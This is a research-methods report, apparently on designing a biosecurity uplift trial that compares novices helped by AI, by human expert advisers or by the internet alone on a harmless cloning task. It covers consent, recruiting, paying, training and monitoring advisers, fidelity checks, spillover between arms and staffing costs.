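Participants need to know that the trial has three arms, that they will be assigned to one at random and, if the arms are equal in size, that two-thirds of them will have no human adviser. Kelly and colleagues recommend telling participants about the AI and the logging of their activity, asking for separate consent to each use of their data, and checking that they have understood. A good comprehension question for this trial would be what happens if a participant asks an adviser about something out of scope.

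Some designs require the researchers to withhold information from participants. If the task includes mislabelled samples, the consent form can warn that some materials may be faulty without identifying them. An organiser might also want to hide whether a person or an AI is answering, so that participants' expectations don't affect the results. The ethics board would have to approve this, and participants should agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them about who is answering. The researchers should also tell them the truth afterwards. It would be hard to hide whether the adviser is a person or an AI, because chatbots reply much faster than people.

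It is harder to decide whether to pay bonuses for success. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance in uplift studies, but a bonus also gives people a reason to break the rules. Most of the participants who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff on hourly pay with no performance bonus, which the researchers consider a reason to trust that they didn't cheat.

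A success bonus would also be unfair in a trial with an adviser arm, because how much participants earned would depend partly on an assignment they had no control over. With a $500 bonus and the invented success rates used earlier (20%, 35% and 60%), participants would earn an average of $100 with the internet alone, $175 with AI and $300 with an adviser.

A fairer option is to give the bonus to the best-performing fifth of each arm, so that everyone starts the trial with the same chance of earning it. Active Site paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. A bonus for staying to the end is simple and doesn't favour any arm if people drop out of each arm at similar rates. It should be small enough that nobody feels unable to leave. Active Site told participants they could withdraw without losing pay for the time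 they had already worked.

Giving only some participants an expert adviser does not harm the others in the way that withholding an effective treatment can harm a patient. Nobody in this trial needs to learn cloning, and people in the internet-only arm are no worse off than if the trial had never taken place. They risk a frustrating summer, which the organiser can justify by paying them fairly and being honest about their chances of success. This argument would be much weaker if the trial were part of a university course, where students are entitled to teaching.

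The Active Site results are mildly reassuring. Participants in both arms reported similar frustration on a standard questionnaire. Twelve people in the internet-only arm and 13 in the AI arm left early or missed too many sessions. But people may resent missing out on a human teacher more than missing out on a chatbot. Kelly and colleagues recommend asking about harms in the same way in every arm and treating a difference in dropout rates as a possible warning sign.

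They also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study. Participants in an adviser trial could get access to the ordinary commercial models, but not to versions without safeguards. Those who had no adviser could also take a class with one once the researchers have collected all the results. For 100 people, two-hour classes in groups of ten would take only 20 hours of advisers' time.

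### Documents for the application

There is no published application for an adviser arm that applicants could copy. The documents listed below cover the issues above, and most can go to more than one reviewer.

| Document | What it should contain | Main reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study plan | The three arms, the task, the pilot and the conditions for stopping | All |
| Participant information and consent form | The chance of joining each arm, recording, withheld information and limits on confidentiality | Ethics board |
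| Adviser contract and consent form | Work duties and research uses, in separate documents | Ethics board, lawyer |
| Recruitment notices and payment schedule | The exact wording of advertisements, hourly pay and any bonus | Ethics board |
| Advisers' scope and referral procedure | Permitted topics, who decides difficult cases and how quickly | Ethics board, advisory board |
| Data plan | Storage, access, deletion and the protection of advisers' identities | Ethics board, advisory board |
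| Biosafety application | Organisms, materials, permitted procedures, training and waste | Biosafety committee |
| Misuse assessment | Hazards from the advice, the transcripts and publication | Advisory board, dual-use official |
| Advisory board's terms | Members, interests, voting rights and grounds for withholding details | Lawyer, funders |
| Legal memo | Export status of the task, foreign advisers and participants, and insurance | Institution's leaders |
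| Incident plan | Injuries, dangerous questions, threats and who can pause the trial | All |
| Follow-up plan | The explanation participants receive afterwards and any classes for those without advisers | Ethics board |

The misuse assessment and the legal memo should come first, because either could lead the organiser to change the task. The organiser can then submit the ethics and biosafety applications at the same time.

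## Recruiting specialists who will serve as advisers

No biosecurity trial is known to have hired advisers, so most of the evidence on recruiting them comes from studies that hired experts for other work, such as grading plans or competing against AI. METR warns that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, but its warning is about trials in which the experts themselves use AI.

### The job description

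The organiser should write the job description before approaching anyone. Otherwise they may be tempted to hire the most impressive person who says yes and change the job to suit them.

| Requirement | Why it matters | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current bench skill in the proxy task | Advisers have to recognise faults with today's kits and equipment | Ask when the candidate last did the technique, then have them diagnose two failed experiments from photographs and notes |
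| Ability to teach novices | Beginners often describe a problem badly or don't notice it | Watch a short text conversation with someone who has never worked in a laboratory |
| Availability at fixed hours | Participants can ask for help only during sessions | Agree a rota, including reserve dates, before signing the contract |
| Willingness to be recorded | Staff have to monitor the conversations and compare the advice with the AI's | Show the consent form before the interview |

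Advisers' bench skills have to match the trial's task, because someone who grows human cells every day may not have designed a plasmid for years. Advisers in a cloning trial would need to spot an unworkable design as well as explain a failed reaction. The AI's usefulness also varied by task in Hong and colleagues' trial, where it helped more with cell culture than with cloning.

Fixed hours will probably exclude more candidates than any other requirement. Active Site's 39 sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August, almost five a week, so a specialist with one free afternoon a week could have covered only about eight of them. A summer trial suits people who teach during term, though many of them use the summer for their own research.

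### Why a famous virologist may be a worse choice

Suppose a virologist and a technician both apply to advise on a cloning task. The virologist runs a department and last cloned DNA herself fifteen years ago, while the technician has prepared the same undergraduate cloning class every term for six years. When a participant writes "nothing grew", the technician has probably seen it happen dozens of times and knows what to ask first. Most of the virologist's expertise is in viruses, which the task doesn't involve. Her time also costs more, and she is more likely to know things that the study forbids her to discuss.

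Eminent specialists may also misjudge beginners. The virologists who forecast the Active Site results expected far more novices to succeed than did.

Some evidence from outside biology suggests that professional experience is a poor guide to performance in an unfamiliar setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AI and several groups of people could shift opinions on UK policy in text conversations. Professional fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, shifted opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Members of the public who had done well in a persuasion contest shifted them by 7.2 points and were paid about a sixth as much per hour. The two groups took part in different experiments and the gap is well within the margin of error, so the fundraisers may have been just as good.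 But their experience gave them no visible advantage over people selected for their performance on the task itself.

An organiser can also test candidates, but on a much smaller scale than the persuasion contest, which took 9,475 conversations, more than any laboratory trial could run. Three 20-minute conversations with pilot volunteers would be enough to reject a candidate who lectures or solves the wrong problem, but not to rank the good candidates.

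Hiring technicians or teaching assistants changes what the organiser can conclude from the trial. Gupta and colleagues' rating scale puts teaching assistants one step below expert level, so an AI that matched them would still fall short of an expert educator. The best candidates are people with both a doctorate and teaching experience, such as postdoctoral researchers and lecturers who run practical classes. If there are too few of them, the organiser can accept technicians and teaching assistants, but should then describe the comparison as one with experienced laboratory instructors.

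Because the task is harmless and commonly taught, the organiser can look for all these people in any branch of biology.

### How many specialists other studies found

Gupta and colleagues provide the best figures on the supply of specialists. They recruited 46 technical experts (12 in chemistry, 12 in biology, 11 in radiological weapons and 11 in nuclear weapons) and 32 operational experts, who knew about terrorism or organised crime from research, the military, intelligence or police work. The total was 67 rather than 78 because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people.

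Technical experts needed a PhD in the field, a nearly finished one, or specific expertise in these weapons. For the radiological and nuclear work, decades in technical roles at a reactor also qualified. The criteria didn't include teaching experience, which graders don't need.

The researchers recruited experts in much the same way as participants, through professors and other specialists they already knew, university mailing lists and social media. They invited over 7,000 people to participate, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study. They don't report how many specialists they approached to recruit 12 biologists.

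Twelve biologists were enough because their job was to grade plans. The 139 biology participants produced 184 plans, including those they revised on a second day. Two technical experts graded each plan, which comes to 368 gradings, or about 31 per biologist, plus extra gradings where graders disagreed. The experts received finished plans through an online platform, so they could presumably work in the evening or at weekends, although the study doesn't report their hours.

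Advisers need to respond faster than graders, because an adviser who is an hour late leaves a participant stuck, while a grader who is a day late only slightly delays the analysis. Gupta and colleagues found even grading costly and hard to scale, and suggest having AI produce first scores for experts to check. An adviser arm can't save time this way, because advice drafted by an AI would no longer be a human alternative to AI.

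Their study gave each participant a facilitator, a practice worth copying. Each facilitator looked after between five and 15 people, checked on their progress and solved technical problems. In an adviser arm, facilitators could deal with logins and missing equipment, leaving the specialists to answer questions about biology. Every arm should have facilitators, so that the adviser is the only difference between arms.

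### Debaters and fundraisers as a precedent

Hackenburg and colleagues faced a staffing problem more like that of an adviser arm, because their experts held live conversations at set times. To give people the best possible chance against AI, they recruited experts, gave them time to prepare, and offered them a financial incentive to do well.

| Group | How the researchers found them | Hourly pay | Notice | Preparation | Average bonus per conversation |
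| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87 contest winners | A four-round contest among 1,154 online workers | £24 | 4 days | 3 hours of contest conversations | About £8 |
| 56 elite debaters | Results in major international debating competitions | £30 | 21 days | About 8 paid hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | About £8.50 |
| 19 professional fundraisers (18 in a second experiment) | AppcoUK, a fundraising firm | £140 | 7 days | Unpaid, in their own time | None |

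The four best performers in each group also won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major competition, and four were world champions. Competition results are easy to check and relevant to the job, but biology has no equivalent ranking of people who teach beginners lab work, which is another reason to test candidates. The researchers also thank someone for helping to recruit and organise the debaters. An adviser trial could similarly ask someone who runs university practical classes to introduce candidates.

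The debaters accepted less than a quarter of the fundraisers' hourly rate, probably partly because they were attracted by the contest itself and by the bonuses, which averaged £159 per debater. Scientists may also accept modest pay if they are interested in teaching or in the trial's result.

In a study of short, separate conversations, the human experts and AI models were logged in at the same time, in four-hour windows each day. People assigned to a human were still less likely to be matched with a partner, because an expert had to be free. This did not affect the study's comparison with AI. In an eight-week trial, though, a participant who can't reach an adviser isn't receiving the help the trial is meant to measure, so the rota needs a reserve adviser for every session.

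The precedent is encouraging about workload, because the experts often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective. But the conversations had a median length of only 14 minutes and each debater held about 18 of them, which is far less work than a summer of advising.

### Paying advisers

An organiser could copy the debaters' pay except for the bonus for each conversation, which was £15 multiplied by the debater's effectiveness relative to the AI. An adviser paid for participants' success would have a reason to go beyond the rules, for example by contacting participants after hours or choosing their materials. A flat rate for each shift, with a modest bonus for completing the rota, is safer. If the organiser wants to reward good advice, reviewers who don't know the participants' results could score a sample of conversations.

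No standard rate for advisers has been published, and Gupta and colleagues don't report what they paid their experts. A reasonable starting point is what the person could earn by teaching or consulting for the same hours. Pay should cover training, preparation and time spent waiting for questions, and everyone on the same shift should get the same rate.

Advisers' pay would be a small part of the budget. Text chat with one adviser for every ten people would take about 1,200 adviser hours, by the earlier estimate. That would cost $90,000 at $75 an hour, or $240,000 at $200 an hour (both rates are invented). These totals, which exclude training and reserves, are about 5% and 13% of the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost.

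### Why specialists refuse

Searches have found no study of why specialists turn down this kind of work. There is some direct evidence about time as a reason, but the other reasons below are mostly inferred from what the job involves.

Specialists' limited time is the best-documented obstacle to recruiting them. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who studied AI in legal work and recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Only 32% of the experts the researchers invited took part, although the interviews lasted at most 70 minutes. Presumably fewer would agree to weeks of advising. If one in ten accepted, the organiser would have to approach 100 specialists to hire ten. Short shifts, work from home and dates announced well in advance should help.

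Goodwill can replace pay only for small requests. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. None were paid, on the grounds that they were motivated to advance the field. These researchers named time and funding among the main barriers to running their own studies with human subjects, so few of them would be likely to give up a summer without pay.

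Specialists may worry about their reputations, since they could look worse than a chatbot. After the AI had beaten the debaters as a group, 43 of the 56 came back for another round, which suggests that this risk doesn't deter everyone. However, debaters are used to losing in public, and scientists may not be. The organiser can reassure candidates that the study will not publish any individual adviser's results. Since 13 debaters did not return, it would also be wise to hire a few more advisers than the rota needs.

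Employers may also object. Many universities limit outside work, often to about a day a week, and a biotechnology company may treat its staff's know-how as a trade secret. A one-page letter for the candidate's employer should state the task, the hours and the funder, and explain that advisers discuss only published methods. The trial team could also contract with the employer and pay it for the candidate's time, which would establish the employer's consent.

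Some biologists won't want their name connected with research on biological weapons, so the organiser should show them the task, the permitted topics and the approvals. Others may suspect that the trial exists to make an AI company's product look safe. They need to know who is paying, who can block publication and where the organiser has registered the main outcome. Being vague about the trial's purpose might attract more advisers at first, but an adviser who learns the truth partway through could leave.

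Contracts with AI companies could exclude some of the best-qualified people. Specialists who write test questions for these companies, or look for dangerous behaviour in their models, may have agreed to keep the work confidential or not to help competitors. It isn't known how common such terms are. The closest evidence comes from Paskov and colleagues, who got only one AI company employee to take part despite repeated attempts, and think limits on disclosure are the likely reason.

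Advisers don't have to use or discuss any company's model, so many contracts may not apply. Candidates should check theirs before the organiser trains them. A company that provides models for the trial could also waive the restrictions on its own contractors, and the best time to ask is while negotiating access to the models. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that a contract can protect the right to publish, and the access contract might include the waiver in the same way. But Paskov and colleagues caution that such terms depend on each side's bargaining power.

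### Where to look

No study has compared these channels for recruiting advisers, so the advantages and biases below are largely inferred. Expert networks are companies that connect clients with specialists for paid consultations.

| Channel | Main advantage | Likely selection bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | Many people who already teach the task to beginners | Junior staff with free summers; shared habits if they come from one department |
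| Contract research firms | Regular hours and replacements for absent staff | Whoever the firm can spare; people who do the work well but rarely explain it |
| National laboratories | Experienced staff whose background the employer knows | People used to formal procedures, some with hazardous knowledge they would have to withhold |
| Expert networks | Speed, and access to unusual specialities | Confident talkers who enjoy consulting; people who also work for AI companies |

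University teaching laboratories are the best place to start, because they have people with the two skills that are hardest to train, bench work and teaching. The organiser should use several universities and avoid those that supply most of the participants. A contract research firm would make a good reserve, because one agreement can provide a whole team with relevant experience, as it did with AppcoUK in the persuasion study.

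National laboratories are a good source of advisers for trials they run themselves. Los Alamos, for example, paid for Romero-Severson and colleagues' pilot out of its internal research programme. An outside organiser would have to negotiate for staff time and might wait months for an agreement. Expert networks usually sell single calls rather than regular shifts over a summer, so they are more useful for filling a gap than for building a team.

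Personal recommendations can supplement any of these channels, but they soon run out. In the later rounds of Paskov and colleagues' search for interviewees, people often recommended somebody already on the list. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 worked at US institutions and 13 were men. If advisers recommend their friends, the group may likewise consist of people who trained in the same few laboratories and teach in the same way.

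However they are recruited, specialists who volunteer to teach strangers for weeks are probably more enthusiastic about teaching and better at it than the average specialist. This can make the AI look less useful than it would compared with a typical specialist. With the hypothetical success rates used earlier (20% with the internet alone, 35% with AI and 60% with an adviser), the AI provides 38% of the adviser's benefit. If typical specialists would have raised the success rate only to 45%, the AI's share would be 60%.

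The organiser can't remove this bias but can help readers judge it by recording how many people came through each recruitment channel, how many passed the test conversations and how many accepted the job. The organiser can also ask everyone who declines for their main reason, which takes little effort. Publishing the answers would give the next organiser direct evidence of why people refuse.

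## Making the advisers' help uniform

If advisers may help however they like, participants in the same arm get very different help. For example, when a participant sends a photograph of an empty dish and writes "nothing grew", one adviser might ask two questions and find the cause in five minutes, while another, equally qualified, might send a page about everything that can go wrong. Requiring all advisers to send the same prepared answer would make the help uniform, but participants would no longer really be consulting an expert.

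The best compromise is for the organiser to set when advisers are available, how quickly they reply, how long they may spend and which tools they may use, while letting them decide what to ask and what to recommend.

Trials already treat the AI roughly this way. Hong and colleagues controlled which companies' models participants could use, on which devices and during which hours, but not the models' answers. They blocked all other models to reduce variation in the strength of the help.

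### The alternatives

The main problem with a script is that it makes the adviser unnecessary. Once the answers are written down, the organiser could give participants the document, and the trial would measure how good the document is. The script's writers would also have to predict novices' mistakes, which specialists may not be good at.

Some evidence supports restricting what helpers say. Michelene Chi and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from Human Tutoring*, studied tutors who were helping schoolchildren understand a text about the circulatory system. In a second experiment, they told tutors to use prompts instead of explaining or giving feedback, and the children learned just as much. But those children had the information in front of them, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may be missing a fact that prompting can't supply.

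Setting no rules for advisers would be the most realistic option, but one adviser might give a participant four minutes and another might give forty. Readers then couldn't tell whether a good result came from expertise or from extra time. Using a single adviser for everyone would remove the differences between advisers, but the result would reflect only that person's help.

Manuals for psychotherapy trials typically set a treatment's goals and techniques but let the therapist choose the words. An adviser manual modeled on these would be too restrictive if it required every adviser to ask the same diagnostic questions first, because knowing which question to ask is a large part of an adviser's expertise.

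*The Canadian Healthy Life Trajectories Initiative (HeLTI) Trial*, the protocol for a study of lifestyle support before pregnancy, is a closer model. It sets the length, number and frequency of sessions, but the researchers expect the amount of help to vary with each woman's needs. They also use a manual and session checklists, so they control content more than an adviser trial should.

Some advisers will still be better than others when they all work under the same conditions, so the trial needs enough advisers to allow for the remaining variation.

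### The adviser manual

These rules are for an adviser who helps by text chat, with notes where other forms of contact need different rules. The time limits are suggestions to test in the pilot.

| Item | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Starting a conversation | The participant starts it. The adviser may then ask questions and point out problems the participant has missed |
| Response time | A first reply within five minutes during sessions, and no contact outside them |
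| Length of help | Up to 20 minutes per conversation and 40 minutes per participant per session |
| Images | Both sides may send photographs and drawings, and advisers may link to public web pages and videos |
| Demonstrations and equipment | On video or in person, advisers may demonstrate with spare equipment but may not touch a participant's samples or instruments |
| Uncertainty | Advisers say they are unsure, give their best guess and may spend ten minutes checking ordinary references. They don't ask other advisers |
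| AI | Advisers use no AI tools, including writing assistants and AI summaries in search results |
| Questions outside the permitted scope | Advisers follow the study's referral procedure |

**Starting a conversation.** A chatbot normally waits for a question, so the adviser should too. An adviser who checks on people unprompted is closer to a supervisor. The drawback of waiting is that some participants may hardly ask anything. In Hong and colleagues' AI arm, total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Facilitators could give participants in every arm the same weekly reminder to use whatever help they have.

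**Response time.** Suppose each participant asks two questions per session and each question takes eight minutes to answer. An adviser with ten participants would be busy for 160 of the 240 minutes. If questions arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 minutes. Assigning five participants to each adviser cuts the wait to four minutes but doubles the earlier estimate of about 1,200 adviser hours. Advisers who can handle two chats at once would need less time, so the pilot should measure actual waits before the organiser sets the rota.

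The organiser should limit how long advisers can help each participant, because a generous adviser could otherwise spend a whole afternoon with one person. Chatbots rarely have such a limit, so a tight one for advisers would favour the AI. The limit should be high enough that few conversations reach it, and the organiser should report how many do.

In the Active Site trial, 60% of participants in the AI arm uploaded images for the models to analyse. Advisers need to see participants' images too. They should also be free to recommend videos, since participants can already watch them and a knowledgeable colleague would do the same.

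An adviser should not handle a participant's sample, because the result would then partly reflect the adviser's skill. The only exception is immediate danger, when anyone should step in.

Experts often have to guess, and forbidding guesses would make their advice more reliable but less useful. Advisers should instead say when they are guessing. Letting advisers consult each other is a bigger problem than guessing. If five advisers share their answers, each participant is in effect helped by a team, and one adviser's mistake can reach all the participants.

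Advisers are banned from using AI because passing on a chatbot's answers would make the adviser arm more like the AI arm. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network used by the internet-only arm. Advisers could use laptops with the same restrictions, but a remote adviser would still have a phone, so the ban would also depend on trusting advisers to follow it.

Many specialists now use AI at work, so an adviser without it is somewhat artificial. This is a good objection if the trial is meant to show what a consultant can offer today, but it matters less if the aim is to compare AI with human expertise. An organiser who wants to study experts with AI should add a separate arm for them.

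### An answer within the rules and some outside them

For example, the participant with the empty dish is trying to grow harmless bacteria containing a plasmid that makes them glow. The adviser asks, "Which antibiotic is in the dish, and which one does your plasmid protect against?" She checks and finds that they are different. He explains that the antibiotic would have killed the bacteria even if everything else had worked. He suggests repeating the step with a matching dish and adds that he can't yet tell whether she has the right DNA.

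Another adviser might have asked about the control dish first and taken ten minutes longer to find the cause. The rules would also allow this, and the difference between the two advisers is part of what the trial measures.

The adviser would break the rules by pasting in a chatbot's checklist, or by coming to the laboratory and preparing the next dish himself. He would also break them by writing, "Two people did this last week, so take a dish from the other shelf." This last violation is the easiest to overlook because a good teacher would naturally give that answer, but it gives the participant information from other participants' experience as well as the adviser's knowledge.

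### Training and certifying advisers

Behavioural medicine has the most developed methods for making advisers' help uniform, because its treatments often consist of conversations. In *A RCT to explore the effectiveness of supporting adherence to nebuliser medication*, Bradley, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 305 adults at 19 cystic fibrosis centres to a programme that helped them keep up their inhaled treatment, and 303 to usual care. The 32 health professionals who delivered the programme came from several disciplines, so the researchers needed to make their help consistent.

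Training took eight days. The professionals then took a written test and a practical assessment. In the practical assessment, assessors used a checklist to score what each professional covered and how well they did it, and the pass mark was 90%. Bradley and colleagues took this figure from Borrelli's *The Assessment, Monitoring, and Enhancement of Treatment Fidelity* (2011) because skills often deteriorate after training.

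The first practical assessment used a mock patient, and 26 of 27 professionals passed at the first attempt. For later types of session, the assessors scored conversations with real patients. Nine of 30 professionals failed their first attempt at one type and six of 30 at another, though all passed after more training. The sessions also differed in content, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that passing a role play doesn't guarantee good work with real people.

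Advisers would need less training because they already know the biology and how to teach it. *The OPTIMIZE study*, a trial of treatments for back pain, gives experienced clinicians 12 hours of training, including an eight-hour workshop. A reasonable starting point for advisers is one day on the rules, the chat platform and laboratory safety, followed by a day of practice. The same trainers should teach every adviser. The practice questions should come from a related technique, because rehearsing the trial's own task would give advisers knowledge that an outside expert wouldn't have.

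To certify advisers, the organiser could ask each of them the same 12 questions:

- six ordinary problems that a competent specialist should be able to solve
- two that nobody can answer without asking for more information
- two based on a mistaken belief, such as a participant's confidence that the DNA is fine
- one that is outside the permitted scope
- one that the adviser is unlikely to know the answer to.

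A staff member plays the participant and works from a sheet of facts, revealing each one only when the adviser asks for it. Medical schools similarly train "standardized patients" to present an illness the same way to every student, so that differences in marks come mainly from the students.

Assessors should score compliance with the rules separately from the quality of the advice. The pass mark for the rules could be 90%, with three attempts and feedback after each. The organiser should reject anyone who gives unsafe advice or is often wrong, but shouldn't coach the others towards a model answer, because that would in effect script their advice.

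### Scoring conversations during the trial

Certification only shows that advisers can follow the rules when they know somebody is testing them. Over eight weeks they may start replying more slowly, skipping questions or helping favourite participants for longer. Researchers call this gradual change "drift".

Software can check every conversation for response time, length and links to other websites. People have to judge the rest from a sample of transcripts. Bradley and colleagues aimed to assess at least 20% of sessions, and lowered the pass mark to 80% because they expected some drift. They offered individual feedback and tutoring to anyone who scored less. Average scores in these later checks ranged from 91% to 95% for the three types of session, and one of the 19 centres fell just below 80% overall.

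These averages are hard to interpret. The researchers mostly chose sessions because something had already looked wrong, such as missing recordings or too few treatment plans. Random selection was a reason for only nine assessments. Checking suspect sessions is an efficient way to find problems, but it doesn't show how good a typical session was.

An adviser trial should therefore start with a random sample from each adviser and each week, then add conversations that look suspicious. If each of the 3,900 questions assumed earlier had its own conversation, a 5% random sample would contain 195 conversations. Two reviewers who each spent ten minutes on every sampled conversation would need 65 hours between them. With ten advisers, the sample would include about 20 conversations per adviser. Even if all 20 followed the rules, that adviser could be breaking them in up to 14% of conversations (the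 upper 95% confidence limit).

Staged questions would help fill this gap. During ordinary sessions, a staff member poses as a participant and sends every adviser the same problem. Advisers should agree beforehand to receive some staged questions without knowing which they are. This method is rare in medical trials. In *Surveying knowledge, practice and attitudes towards intervention fidelity*, 58.6% of the trial researchers surveyed had used direct observation and 37% had used audio recordings, but only one had used simulated patients. The method would be much easier by text chat because nobody would have to act convincingly in person.

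Raters shouldn't know the adviser's name or whether the participant succeeded. They also need to agree with each other. Kelly and colleagues suggest an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also suggest practice sessions and checks that raters' standards don't change over time. Pairs of assessors in the cystic fibrosis trial reached 0.84 to 0.93, and they agreed on whether a session had passed in 207 of 213 cases.

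### What to correct

Bradley and colleagues distinguish between monitoring delivery so that researchers can intervene and only assessing it at the end. An adviser trial should do some of each. When an adviser breaks a rule, staff should respond promptly, with feedback after the first breach, retraining after the second and a replacement from the reserve list after the third. When an adviser gives wrong advice, staff should record it but intervene only if it is dangerous. Nobody corrects the AI's mistakes for participants, and if reviewers corrected the adviser's, the trial arm would measure the combined help of the adviser and the reviewers.

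An adviser who scores high for following the rules may still give poor help. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Christian Webb and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of 36 psychotherapy studies. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for how closely therapists followed the treatment and 0.07 for how skilfully they delivered it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Laboratory advice may be different, because an answer about DNA can be plainly right or wrong, but the result is a good reason to publish separate scores for how closely advisers followed the rules and how good their help was.

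Regular meetings are a common way to prevent drift. In *eHealth-Based Behavioral Intervention for Increasing Physical Activity in Persons With Multiple Sclerosis*, a trial with coaching in both arms, the staff meet the lead researcher weekly to discuss strategies and difficult situations. Advisers could also meet weekly, but only to discuss the rules, because swapping solutions to participants' problems would make them a team, which the manual is meant to prevent.

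### Checking that the help reached participants

Perfect delivery is no use if participants don't ask for advice or don't follow it. Borrelli uses a framework that divides fidelity into five domains, each with an equivalent in an adviser arm.

| Domain | Result in the cystic fibrosis trial | What to record in an adviser arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study design | 74% of patients in the programme received the minimum expected sessions | How many participants consulted an adviser, and how often |
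| Training | All the professionals received training, though late joiners missed some tests | Advisers' scores and number of attempts at certification |
| Delivery | Average scores of 79% to 97% by centre | Scores from transcripts and staged questions |
| Receipt | 77% of patients who completed the programme made at least one plan for taking their treatment | Whether participants could restate the advice correctly |
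| Enactment | 88% used the website or app outside sessions | Whether their notebooks show that they followed the advice |

The last row isn't strictly a measure of the adviser's performance. *Fidelity considerations in translational research* describes a rival framework that excludes it, because patients may not use what they have learned even when the clinician has done everything properly. An adviser trial should still record it, to show whether participants followed the advice they were given.

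Without these records, readers might wrongly conclude from a poor result that expert help is useless. *Methods used to address fidelity of receipt in health intervention research* notes that some researchers call this a "Type III error", in which poor delivery makes a potentially effective treatment look ineffective.

### When help leaks between arms

Participants may repeat an adviser's tips to friends in other arms. Paskov and colleagues call this indirect spread "spillover", as distinct from "contamination", where control participants use the forbidden help themselves. Their interviewees suggest staggered schedules, recruitment from a wider area and incentives for following the rules. Participants in different arms of the Active Site trial worked in separate rooms, but students at the same university can still talk after a session.

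A leak can badly distort the comparison with AI. In the invented example used earlier, the success rates were 20% with the internet alone, 35% with AI and 60% with an adviser. If a quarter of the internet-only arm got enough second-hand advice to do as well as the adviser arm, the internet-only success rate would rise to 30%, and the AI would appear to provide 17% of the adviser's benefit instead of 38%. If the same proportion of the AI arm also got this advice, the share would return to 38%, but the differences between arms would be smaller and harder to detect.

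If advice leaked, several internet-only participants might correct the same mistake soon after an adviser had explained it to someone else, and their notebooks might contain an adviser's wording. To make leaks easier to spot, advisers could all use the same unusual nickname for a piece of equipment, and staff could search the other arms' notebooks for it. Finding the nickname wouldn't by itself prove that useful advice had spread.

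Researchers can also check whether the arms become more alike over time. *Implementing a new model of primary care for stroke survivors* describes a trial of 46 general practices and 1,040 patients in which evaluators recorded the practices' usual care and looked for convergence between the intervention and control groups.

The main analysis should include both participants who received a tip and those whose questions advisers declined. As a secondary check, Kelly and colleagues recommend estimating the effect among participants who followed the rules. When Hong and colleagues excluded the four internet-only participants who admitted using AI, none of their conclusions changed.

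### When advisers learn from the trial

By the sixth week, an adviser may have seen the same wrong choice of DNA twenty times and will recognise it at once, partly from experience with this particular task. Participants then get better help in later conversations than in earlier ones, and the adviser arm's results overstate how much a newly consulted specialist would help.

Rising success rates don't prove that an adviser has improved, because participants are learning too. A better test is to repeat equivalent staged questions in weeks one, four and eight. The person asking knows no more each time, so if the adviser reaches the answer faster and after asking fewer questions, the adviser has probably improved.

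Advisers will remember what they have seen, but the organiser can choose people who have taught the technique for years and have less left to learn, forbid advisers to pass on other participants' results, and report early and late conversations separately. Bringing in new advisers halfway through would limit the learning but make recruitment harder.

The AI arm's help may also improve during the trial. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Paskov and colleagues note that a change affecting all participants equally may leave the comparison between arms valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. This also applies to advisers who improve at the same rate.

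### When advisers know what the trial is testing

Advisers need to know that the trial compares them with AI, and this may affect how hard they work. Some will make an unusual effort to beat the AI. Others may put in less effort, perhaps without realising it, because they want AI to look dangerous.

Before training, the organiser should ask advisers how they expect the arms to compare and which result they would prefer. Signs of unusual effort include replies that are much longer than in the pilot, attempts to log in outside sessions, and more care with obvious test questions than with ordinary ones. If these signs vary with the advisers' stated preferences, the organiser should report that, although a handful of advisers is too few to establish a pattern. Staff should not show advisers interim results, and should ask them to teach as they would a new student.

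Participants' expectations could also affect the results. Between weeks two and eight of the Active Site trial, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. Participants without an adviser may likewise think that one would have solved their problems, and give up sooner. Asking participants in all three arms the same questions about effort and expected success every two weeks would show whether this was happening. If effort in the internet-only arm fell before its results worsened, that would suggest that disappointment had widened the gap with the adviser arm.

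## How many advisers and participants the trial needs

Advisers can reply within five minutes only if enough of them are on duty. The organiser also needs enough different advisers, because a result that depends on two or three people is weak evidence about specialists in general.

For the calculations below, suppose Active Site had added an adviser arm of 76 people, the size of its internet-only arm, and kept its 39-day schedule. Hong and colleagues ran a four-hour session each morning and another each afternoon, so half the adviser arm, 38 people, would attend each session.

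### Adviser hours and cost

With one adviser for every six participants, 38 people need 6.3 advisers, which means seven on duty:

7 advisers × 4 hours × 2 sessions × 39 days = 2,184 hours

If nobody works both sessions, the trial needs 14 advisers, each on duty for 156 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total of 2,184 hours would cost $327,600, or 17% of the original trial's $1.9 million cost.

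The table covers different ratios and wages. As before, the waits are calculated assuming that each participant asks two questions per session, that each question takes eight minutes, and that participants always go to their own adviser.

| Participants per adviser | On duty | Average wait | Total hours | Cost at $75 an hour | Cost at $150 | Cost at $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
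| 4 | 10 | 3 minutes | 3,120 | $234,000 | $468,000 | $624,000 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 minutes | 2,184 | $164,000 | $328,000 | $437,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 minutes | 1,248 | $94,000 | $187,000 | $250,000 |

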